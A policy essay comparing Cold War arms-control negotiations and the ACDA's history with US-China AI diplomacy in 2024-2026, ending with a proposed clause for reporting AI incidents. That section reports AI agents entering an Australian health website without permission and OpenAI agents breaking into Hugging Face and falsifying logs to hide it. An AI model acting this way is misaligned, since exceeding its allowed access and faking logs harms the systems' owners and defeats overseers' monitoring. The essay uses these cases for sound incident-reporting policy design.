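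Daley thinks the three problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, the missing information leaves doubt, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand more access. To slow this cycle, he wants monitoring equipment that lets the inspected country check exactly what information leaves the building, a property he calls filterability. He also wants jointly trusted experts to test claims about cheating before negotiating positions harden. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, though it is an imperfect one because it took two decades and worked within existing arms control institutions.

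The test ban supports the third warning well but the cycle only partly. Soviet fear of espionage limited inspections, and American opponents of the ban exploited the remaining doubt. But better seismometers outside the Soviet Union later reduced that doubt. Remote monitoring might not work as well for AI, since a distant sensor cannot tell one program from another on the same chips. Daley concedes that nobody has shown that filterability works against a determined state.

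### SALT I and the back channel

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation throughout. He had little freedom at first. According to Tal's *SALT Begins*, he had to clear his statements with Washington. By late 1970 the talks had stalled. The Soviets wanted to limit only anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles, while the Americans wanted to limit offensive missiles at the same time.

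In 1971, an existing private channel between Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, broke an impasse that the official delegations had not. On 9 January, Kissinger used it to offer an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) agreement if a freeze on offensive missiles came with it. According to *Nixon and Arms Control*, the White House wanted to get past both Soviet resistance and its own interagency process, and it kept the effort secret from senior national security officials. On 20 May, the two governments announced that they would work on an ABM agreement along with some limits on offensive weapons. A year later, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty limiting ABMs and a five-year agreement freezing the number of missile launchers.

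It also left Smith negotiating in Vienna without knowing what his own government had offered. In a transcript in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Kissinger complained to Dobrynin on 11 May 1971 that the Soviet negotiator was accepting "my proposition to you which Gerry Smith doesn't know about". In the Foreword to *Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger recalls that he and Nixon designed his instructions together and that Nixon was not interested in the technical details of SALT. So nobody outside the White House reviewed the offer before Kissinger made it.

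The worst confusion concerned submarines. Kissinger had not settled in the private talks whether the freeze covered missiles on submarines, and Smith and his colleague Raymond Garthoff later blamed such gaps on his working without specialists. Kissinger returned from a secret trip to Moscow in April 1972 with ceilings of 62 modern Soviet submarines and 950 launchers, but the delegations still had to turn these numbers into a text. The Soviets would have to retire older launchers as they built up to the ceiling, so the number they retired depended on where the counting started. On 21 May, five days before the signing, Kissinger told Smith that a starting figure of 48 submarines was unacceptable and that it should be about 41 to 43, because he needed some retirements "for Congressional reasons" (Kissinger, 1972, *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs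 (Kissinger)*).

The two sides also disagreed about which submarine launchers counted towards the 950. In *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, Smith reported that he had just given the Soviets a version that counted every type, with a fallback that counted only modern ones. In another message, about missiles on old diesel submarines, he told Kissinger that it was easier to state the conditions than to draft them, and that he had done what he could in the time available. By then the leaders clearly wanted an agreement, but the delegation lacked time and a clear account of what Kissinger had agreed.

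Arms Control Wonk (2012) blames the back channel for "repeated perturbations" and adds that Soviet negotiators knew about it and sometimes tried to exploit that knowledge. Still, having specialists present did not remove every ambiguity. The freeze barred the Soviets from building more "heavy" missiles but did not define "heavy". The American delegation asked for a definition, but the Soviets refused, so the Americans could only state their own view. The Soviets later deployed the SS-19, a missile that many Americans thought broke the rule. By February 1978, complaints about Soviet compliance with SALT I were serious enough that the US government sent the Senate a detailed summary of them, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*.

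### The START treaty

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) took far longer. Its final negotiating session was on 29 July 1991, nine years and one month after the first, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991). Linton Brooks, the chief American negotiator, said the first draft had been 59 pages long and the finished document was over 600. The telegram lists 44 American and 34 Soviet delegation members besides the two ambassadors, about a third of them military officers.

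The delegations negotiated for only part of the nine years. The Soviets broke off talks in November 1983, when American missiles arrived in Europe, and the two governments did not agree to resume until January 1985. President Reagan left office without a START treaty. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on START, his successor, George H.W. Bush, ordered a review of the American position, and two committees of officials then worked on the delegation's instructions. Bush approved them on 19 June 1989, two days before talks resumed.

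After that, negotiators worked at several levels. Foreign ministers and presidents dealt with the largest disputes, and groups of experts met between summits to narrow the rest. The Soviet side at one such meeting, in Moscow in May 1990, included members of the Geneva delegation, a colonel, and officials from the foreign ministry and the Council of Ministers (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Embassy in Moscow to the Department of State*, 1990). The delegations in Geneva turned the results into treaty text.

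The START delegations based their joint draft of the inspection rules on the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, and extended its rules where START required more, according to a telegram in the Reagan Library. Practical trials also helped. Before the treaty took effect, each country agreed to exhibit some of its weapons to the other, under an agreement that could not give the visitors diplomatic immunity. The lawyers instead protected them with a formula borrowed from earlier trial verification experiments, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Mock inspections got staff at the bases used to visitors. Brigadier General Govan of the American inspection agency recalled that a few years earlier the navy would hardly have let the US Army into a submarine facility, let alone the Russians.

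The final protocol on inspections had 18 sections and 12 annexes. Brooks counted 12 types of inspection and more than 80 types of notification. The Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness*, a Russian account, counts 16 types of inspection, presumably because it divides them differently.

The negotiators' last statements show how much detail this work involves. One established that the English "metric ton" and the Russian "ton" both mean 1,000 kilograms. Another dealt with missile motors whose solid fuel could be removed without wrecking them, a technology that neither side was using yet. The rules for destroying certain missiles assumed this was impossible. If either country started making such motors, it had to tell the other at the next meeting of a joint commission, and the two would decide whether the rules needed changing. A cap on training compute could carry a similar clause.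 Professionals also made mistakes. On the last day, the Americans handed over an obsolete version of one statement and had to replace it that afternoon.

Politicians gave START its decisive pushes. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dropped a demand that had tied START to the ABM treaty. In February 1990 two senior senators warned Bush that Congress would not keep funding several new weapons without a breakthrough in arms control. In 1991 Bush told his team to "sprint" for a treaty before a summit in Moscow, and they finished two days before the signing. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later, with the treaty still unratified. In 1992 diplomats negotiated a protocol that brought in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as Russia, and START entered into force in December 1994.

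### Did the negotiators make the difference?

A government that seriously wants an agreement will usually appoint a large delegation and then sign a treaty, so the two would go together even if the delegation contributed nothing. Political will could also explain why START had better inspections than SALT I. Khrushchev would not accept more than three inspections a year, whereas Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader in 1991, accepted a system of them. The START negotiators also had two decades of precedents, which makes it hard to say how much their skill added.

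The choice of cases is another problem. All three involve the same two superpowers and government-owned weapons, and each produced a treaty of some kind. A fair test would also include skilled delegations that failed. Daley mentions one example, the attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which broke down over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. Even a full set of successes and failures could not show how the SALT talks would have gone with Smith in the room.

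The record gives little evidence that more professionals produce a treaty faster. After official talks had stalled, Kissinger's private offer led to an announcement in just over four months, while START was the slowest of the three despite its large staff. But Harriman finished in ten days partly because he already had a Western draft that needed few changes. Preparation seems to save time once leaders have decided to agree, and it may not help before then.

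The evidence on precision is better because it comes from cases where the leaders' wishes were not in doubt. In May 1972 both leaders wanted to sign within days, but their negotiators could not say which submarine missiles the agreement would count. In July 1991 both presidents were also in a hurry, but their negotiators had already agreed on the definition of a ton. Kissinger's secrecy was not the only difference between the two summits, but it is hard to see how informing Smith earlier could have made the submarine clauses worse. Specialists also leave terms undefined and make mistakes, as they did with the "heavy" missile and the earthquake figures. But they can discover that two governments mean different things by the same number, provided the other side will talk and someone has collected the data.

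How long these treaties lasted had little to do with the length of their texts or the quality of their preparation. The partial test ban has lasted since 1963 with five articles and no inspections. The ABM treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, and START until it expired in 2009. The comprehensive test ban had the most thorough technical preparation and has never entered into force. START's survival after the Soviet collapse is the strongest evidence that diplomats helped a treaty last. Without the 1992 protocol, START would not clearly have bound the three other new states with Soviet missiles on their territory, though the protocol also depended on each of those governments wanting to join.

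## Who has negotiated on AI for the United States and China, and what came of it?

The United States and China have confirmed only two formal government sessions on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one during trade talks in September 2026. By comparison, American and Soviet negotiators met for years before they finished START. Most of what the United States and China have agreed on AI came out of summits.

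### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping authorised the Geneva talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department, led the Chinese one. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), describes the American delegation as a team of technical experts and the Chinese one as political and foreign policy officials.

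Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Center gave a similar account in an interview for WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, saying that the Americans took their mandate seriously and that the Chinese, though courteous, "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". China's foreign ministry said after the meeting that its officials had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and argued for the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI. So both governments agree that China raised the restrictions. Center saw this as a diversion, but a Chinese official could reasonably answer that chip controls were the main thing the United States was doing about Chinese AI.

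Participants also disagree about why China showed so little interest in loss of control. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks China cared less than American companies did about building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, so the danger seemed remote. He adds that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China is uninterested in artificial general intelligence. He points out that the heads of leading Chinese AI companies complain of having too little computing power to keep up. Sullivan's explanation implies that China will worry more as its own models improve, while Remler's implies that American negotiators should expect China to use its lag behind the United States to seek concessions.

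In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima, and both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the decision itself, so it is narrower than the agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control that the Los Angeles Times describes. An AI system could still analyse early-warning data or recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision. MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither country's restraint depended on the other's, and that the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. Each side therefore gave up very little. Sullivan still valued the statement as "a breaking of the seal", and he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest.

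### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The administration changed its mind because of an American AI model, Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, after it had discovered previously unknown software flaws, and said it would not release the model to the public. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to strengthen computer defences has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. The programme included no Chinese institutions, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel.

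Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, but did not state its purpose.

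The first session took place in the United States in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, the two sides held it under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says the session was chaired by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks. Bessent used the pre-summit meetings to work on the incident channel, Berkowitz reports.

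This time the two governments' accounts nearly matched. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that the leaders would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and reports that they would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House announced the same two things, but used Trump's term "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to adopt it. Neither government said which incidents would justify using the channel. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two countries also agreed at the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, which was separate from the AI dialogue.

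Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Two days after Xi went home, Guo told reporters that China wanted the UN to be the main channel for global AI governance, the position it had taken in Geneva. He described the bilateral talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

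### Shenzhen and the November session

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue so far, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary listed neither testing nor human judgement as a topic.

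On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. Two Chinese ministries objected. Three days later Trump and Xi met while attending the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Washington had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared.

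The military understanding became public through a television interview. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three different ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
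- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the third. An officer who approves a list of targets without checking it would arguably satisfy all three.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent said but does not confirm it. Even the submarine ceilings that Kissinger brought back from Moscow in 1972, which specified numbers, caused his negotiators plenty of trouble.

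Also on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement was a change in language from September, when he had resisted guardrails. But Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference.

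It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own session in November. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed one for 27 November and were settling the agenda and participants, but no other outlet is known to have given that date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still carried a caption saying the next dialogue was due that month. Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to Bessent's plan to compare pre-release tests. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

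### "Super intelligence"

Trump said in November that Xi likes the term "super intelligence". Chinese officials have not openly objected to it, but they still use "artificial intelligence" in their own statements, including the foreign ministry's account of the September agreement and the official report on Shenzhen. In October the State Department told staff in a cable to use Trump's term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

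AI researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean something else, a hypothetical system far more capable than people in nearly every field. VOA's report on Shenzhen, which follows the government's usage, quotes Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wants to "ban artificial superintelligence". She means the hypothetical systems, but a reader who had just learned the official meaning could think she wanted to ban every chatbot.

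In an agreement, the ambiguity could change the parties' obligations. Suppose the English text required a warning about "SI incidents" and the Chinese text required one about "AI incidents". If a fairly simple AI program shut down a Chinese power station by mistake, an American lawyer could argue that the program was not superintelligent, so Washington owed no warning. The START negotiators solved a similar problem with tons by recording that the English and Russian words meant the same weight. An AI agreement could likewise keep a different term in each language but give both the same definition.

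### The Treasury and the people in the room

The simplest explanation for the Treasury's role is that Bessent and He were already meeting about trade. In a proposal written with the help of OpenAI's model Astra, Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, argues for keeping the two men in charge. He thinks they have the authority to bring other agencies together and make decisions, whereas earlier dialogues stalled in the bureaucracy. He also argues that AI is now closely tied to investment, financial stability and export controls, all of which concern the Treasury. But he would leave the diplomacy to the State Department and much of the technical work to the White House's science office. He would also include the security agencies and armed forces of both countries. He thinks private companies should advise governments but not negotiate commitments for them.

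Bessent has access to the president, which may help a new dialogue more than technical knowledge would. The State Department, which co-led the American side in Geneva, has lost many staff since then. But the Treasury does not run weapons programmes or test AI models, so other departments would have to carry out most of what Bessent negotiates. The Pentagon, for example, would have to issue orders to put his remarks on CNBC into effect.

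The connection to trade is a bigger risk. Bloomberg reported in its account of Shenzhen that the Treasury and the State Department both helped draft the latest chip restrictions, so Bessent was working on AI safety with China while his department helped limit China's AI industry. If Beijing suspended the trade talks in protest, the AI dialogue would stop too unless someone moved it elsewhere. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI talks, and so does McGuire, even though he favours tighter controls.

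The United States has put a trade negotiator in charge of its AI dialogue with China, although the dialogue does not yet need one. A channel for warning each other about AI incidents requires no trade concessions, because both countries benefit from the warnings. A trade negotiator would be more useful in talks about limiting AI development, because China would probably want easier access to chips in return.

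MacCarthy and Schonander are more concerned about who accompanies the lead official. They blame part of the failure in Geneva on the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, and in July they worried about another mismatch. China was rumoured to be considering Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, as its representative. They advised Washington to send a senior official of matching rank, along with qualified experts from the main government agencies. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, also thinks a senior Chinese representative would help only if both sides brought people who understand cyber operations, intelligence and AI laboratories.

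MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the experts regularly discuss a few risks rather than negotiate: AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each country would explain how it tests for these problems and reduces them, then act on what it learned without waiting for the other. The talks would exclude Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to stop publishing its own models for anyone to download. The two countries would consider red lines only after they had built some trust. McGuire has more ambitious goals, including modest constraints on both countries' AI development.

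The effect of the mismatch is hard to judge because MacCarthy and Schonander have evidence from only one meeting. American scientists also faced a senior Soviet diplomat at the 1958 conference on nuclear testing, and those talks still produced a joint technical report. Center blames the failure in Geneva on a Chinese decision to seek advantage, and Chinese engineers would have had to follow the same instructions as the diplomats. Technical experts probably help more once both governments want to solve a problem. Center sees some signs of that in China, where more researchers now take AI risks seriously and leaders speak about safety more openly. But he also suspects that Beijing may be happy to let Americans worry about AI while China keeps selling its models around the world. Reports of the September session name its two chairs but no technical experts, so it is unclear whether Washington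 took the advice.

The September agreement has already gone a little further than MacCarthy and Schonander recommended. They were open to a promise to get in touch about urgent developments, but thought the formal "crisis management mechanism" Triolo had suggested was too much to hope for in the next phase. The agreement's incident channel is a modest version of that mechanism. It can provide reliable warnings only if the two governments agree on when to use it, whereas each can publish its testing methods without any agreement.

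### Drafting the incident clause

The American and Chinese leaders have in effect told their officials to write a rule requiring each side to warn the other of a serious AI incident. The rule has to be clear enough for a duty officer to apply in the middle of the night. An incident from June 2026 makes a good test. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. EconoTimes reports that this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the website had belonged to China's health ministry, an American duty officer would have needed to be able to tell from the rule whether to warn China.

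The drafter first has to decide what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether it means a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA there are two broad categories: accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A duty to report makes much more sense for accidents, because a government that orders an attack will not announce it. Attacks by criminals are a difficult middle case. Bessent spoke of incidents involving a country's own models, but anyone can download most Chinese models and run them anywhere. If a gang in a third country used one to attack an American bank, China might know nothing about it. A practical rule could cover systems developed or run on a country's territory, and require a report only when that country's government learned of the incident.

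The threshold for reporting matters just as much. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggests reporting whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country, which would include the health website that Chan's focus would leave out. Triolo's threshold would produce more false alarms, but a duty officer can often confirm that an agent got in long before anyone knows what it did there. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, for example, reportedly tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

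The dedicated technical staff Triolo has in mind could answer the calls, and might work in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions. They would be more likely than a diplomat to understand a message about an AI agent's behaviour, but they could not reassure a general who thought an attack was under way. Sisson says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The clause should therefore provide for a technical desk to handle ordinary incidents and a rule for when that desk must alert someone more senior. It should also require a reply, since an unanswered warning might make the sender more nervous.

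A 24-hour deadline could start at the attack or at its discovery. No government could have met a deadline that started at the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out on 11–13 July and, according to its technical report, OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the deadline starts at discovery, the victim may notice the break-in first and suspect the other government. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries about this and thinks it is unclear how either country would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. So the clause should let a government that sees something suspicious ask whether the other side has lost control of a system.

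Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. China's health ministry would need to know which computers the model had entered, when, and how to shut it out. It would not need the model itself or the company's full logs. The software flaw the model used would be the hardest detail to share, because American hospitals might run the same software. Washington could explain how to block the intrusion and withhold the details of the flaw until American users had repaired it. In return, the receiving government could promise not to publish the warning or use it for espionage, although the sender would have trouble checking whether it had been used for espionage.

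The incident channel can't work until OpenAI has to report incidents to the US government, so Triolo puts domestic reporting rules first. California's frontier AI law, as enacted in 2025, normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office. A federal rule for the channel would need a much shorter deadline, a named agency to receive reports, and permission to share some of their contents with a foreign government. It would also need to define incidents to include breaches that cause no physical harm. China would need its own equally fast rule.

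One possible draft, with deadlines chosen only for illustration, would be:

1. Each side will notify the other when it has reason to believe that an AI system developed or operated on its territory, acting outside its operator's instructions, has entered a computer system in the other's territory without permission, or has caused or is about to cause death, serious injury or the failure of an essential service there.
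2. Its technical desk will send a first notice within 12 hours of the government learning of the incident, even if the cause is uncertain, and a fuller one within 72 hours. If the incident may affect nuclear or military command systems, it will inform both leaders' offices immediately.
3. The notice will identify the affected systems, the time of entry and any known way to stop the activity. It may leave out model weights, trade secrets and software flaws that users have not yet repaired.
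4. The receiving side will acknowledge the notice within one hour. It will not publish the notice or use it for any purpose other than responding to the incident.
5. Either side may ask whether a suspected incident comes from a system on the other's territory, and will receive a first answer within 12 hours.
6. Each side will require developers on its territory to report such incidents to a named agency within six hours of discovering them.

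Under this draft, China would hear about the health website within 18 hours of OpenAI discovering the breach, but would have no guarantee that the breach was an accident. A government could disguise an attack by using the channel to report a deliberate intrusion as the work of a runaway agent. Center advised current negotiators to make sure they have a way to "test, press and verify" whatever China agrees to, and Chinese officials would want the same of the United States. Regular practice messages would at least show that both desks answer, but each government would still need its own investigators to judge whether a particular warning was honest.

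## How much capacity to negotiate on AI do governments have now?

Even the incident clause would need a technical desk staffed around the clock, investigators, and lawyers to negotiate its wording with China. Governments rarely publish how many people they have for such work, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), a separate US agency from 1961 to 1999, gives some idea of what the work requires.

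### An agency for arms control

President Kennedy signed the law creating the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in September 1961. He could have given the work to the State Department, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told Congress that disarmament raised technical, scientific and military problems outside the department's usual concerns. The two jobs can also conflict, because the State Department tries to keep relations with other countries friendly, while arms control sometimes means accusing them of cheating. In *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*, Graham (2008), a former senior ACDA official, gives the example of pressing Pakistan over nuclear weapons, which the officials responsible for relations with Pakistan would often oppose. Graham says those officials usually win such arguments inside the department. ACDA's director could take the matter to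 the president.

The law required the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) to carry out and coordinate research, prepare and manage negotiations, take part in verification, and inform the public, according to *Efforts To Improve Management Practices And Increase Resources* (1984), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. ACDA's staff was small, with 189 authorised permanent posts in 1969 and 199 a decade later. Its 1966 budget was about $10 million, of which roughly $6 million paid for outside research.

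ACDA also rehearsed inspections for treaties that nobody had negotiated yet. Its history of the Johnson years, *The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, describes Project CLOUD GAP, a series of trials that ACDA and the Defense Department began in 1962. In the first, teams of four spent five months trying to count the armoured vehicles at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas. In 1964 and 1965 inspectors visited four American missile factories, sometimes with access to the buildings and sometimes only to the perimeter, while other participants tried to evade them. In 1967 four plants staged the destruction of nuclear weapons to test whether inspectors would find it convincing and how much secret information they would pick up. Daley expects inspections of AI data centres to face the same difficulty of convincing inspectors without revealing secrets.

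The research changed ACDA's approach. Early studies assumed that on-site inspectors would do all the checking, but the inspectors would have needed so much access that governments might have refused. Later studies relied more on intelligence that each country gathered itself. ACDA couldn't predict which ideas would suddenly become negotiable, so it studied many at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency used parts of one ACDA-funded study when it drafted its inspection rules for plants that reprocess nuclear fuel.

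Graham says ACDA's main achievement in negotiations was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. He says the agency argued for the treaty almost alone within the government while the State Department was pressing for a shared NATO nuclear force. As a former ACDA official, Graham may be inclined to praise it, but the Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992) also gave it credit, despite calling it "a shadow of its former self". The report doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention would have been ready to sign without ACDA's prodding, technical expertise and institutional memory.

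ACDA's influence depended heavily on the president. After the 1972 election, the Nixon administration dismissed a fifth of its employees and cut its budget by a third, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches*. By 1983 it had only 154 posts, although the United States was negotiating with Moscow over strategic and intermediate-range missiles. GAO found that about 30% of its top jobs were vacant or filled only temporarily for much of that year, and its bureaus reported difficulty staffing delegations. Its outside research budget had fallen to between $1 million and $2 million, and it had used some research money to avoid cutting jobs.

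The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was close to its weakest in the early years of the START talks, which eventually produced the most detailed of the nuclear treaties. The Stimson Center notes that the most influential arms control advisers under Presidents Reagan and Bush worked in the State Department. Governments can evidently negotiate a complicated treaty without relying on a separate agency.

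### The merger

After the Cold War, ACDA had fewer defenders. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, considered it a superfluous "Cold War agency", according to ADST (2016), an oral history organisation for American diplomats. Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* also argued that its mandate no longer made sense. Helms got his chance to close the agency when the Clinton administration needed the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, which ACDA had helped to negotiate. As part of the deal, the administration agreed to merge ACDA into the State Department. The department, whose leaders had wanted the agency for years, absorbed its 250 employees on 1 April 1999, according to Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night* (1999).

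ACDA's leaders negotiated fairly good terms. A new under secretary of state for arms control could attend the relevant meetings of the National Security Council and write to the president through the secretary of state, who could add comments. The State Department also took over leadership of the interagency group on non-proliferation from the White House. But the arms controllers lost their separate legal office and the protection of being a separate institution. A hostile president could neglect ACDA, but a later one could revive it, as had happened in the 1970s. The Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper* (1999) raised concerns that Foreign Service officers would take the new posts and that the technical expertise would not last.

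Some of this capacity did disappear. In 2005 the State Department merged its arms control and non-proliferation bureaus because its inspector general had concluded that the old structure did not suit dangers such as terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, according to GAO's *State Department* (2009). But auditors found that the reorganisation "appeared to lose credibility among staff", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), and senators complained at a 2008 U.S. Senate hearing that well-qualified civil servants had left.

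The 1999 merger that closed ACDA did not prevent further treaties. In 2009 and 2010, American diplomats took about a year to negotiate New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia that had its own inspections, though they could build on the original START. *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (Arms Control Today, December 2026) argues that pre-negotiation capacity, trained personnel, organisational routines and professional relationships have been lost along with the agency. If New START is any guide, much of this survived for at least a decade after the merger, and more recent departures may matter as much.

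### The State Department's losses since 2025

The State Department does not publish staffing figures for the Foreign Service, so the best-known estimates come from the diplomats' union, the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA). According to AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026), the Senior Foreign Service shrank from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, a loss of about 40%. Its members are the department's most experienced career diplomats, and CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026) compares them to generals.

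More than 3,800 employees of all kinds had left the State Department under the Trump administration by March 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Department has cut jobs with deep expertise in Middle East*. That number includes ordinary retirements as well as layoffs and accepted resignation offers, so it overstates the effect of the administration's cuts.

AFSA also surveyed its members in August and September 2026, and 65% of respondents said that changes since January 2025 had harmed relationships with foreign counterparts. But The Straits Times' *US diplomats warn Trump's policies straining ties with allies* reports that only 1,061 of the 6,400 people who were sent the survey answered. Unhappy diplomats also had more reason to reply. A State Department spokeswoman called the survey "very clearly skewed" and blamed "disgruntled employees".

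In Hansler's *As global crises multiply*, the department's spokesman, Tommy Pigott, says that the layoffs "are not having any negative impact" on its ability to respond, plan and carry out operations, and that it now responds faster. The department has also begun hiring new diplomats.

Even if Pigott is right about ordinary operations, the United States could be short of treaty negotiators, who are a small and specialised group. None of the published figures shows how many there are. A retiring ambassador with thirty years in Latin America may never have worked on verification, while a single civil servant who remembers how the START inspection rules were drafted might be very hard to replace. The figures therefore show a large loss of diplomatic experience, but only suggest a loss of the kind of experience an AI treaty would need.

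A president can also leave experts out of negotiations. Hansler reports that Trump's relatives and business associates have led the most sensitive talks, on Iran and Ukraine, often without experienced diplomats who know the region. The Treasury leads the AI talks with China, so the State Department's shortages may matter less until those talks produce something that needs drafting, because the department's lawyers would then have to review the text. On 2 December the department's legal adviser, Brock Dahl, told colleagues that he planned to resign by the end of the month, according to IBTimes UK's *Six Senior State Department Officials Leave* (2026).

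### Who handles AI in Washington

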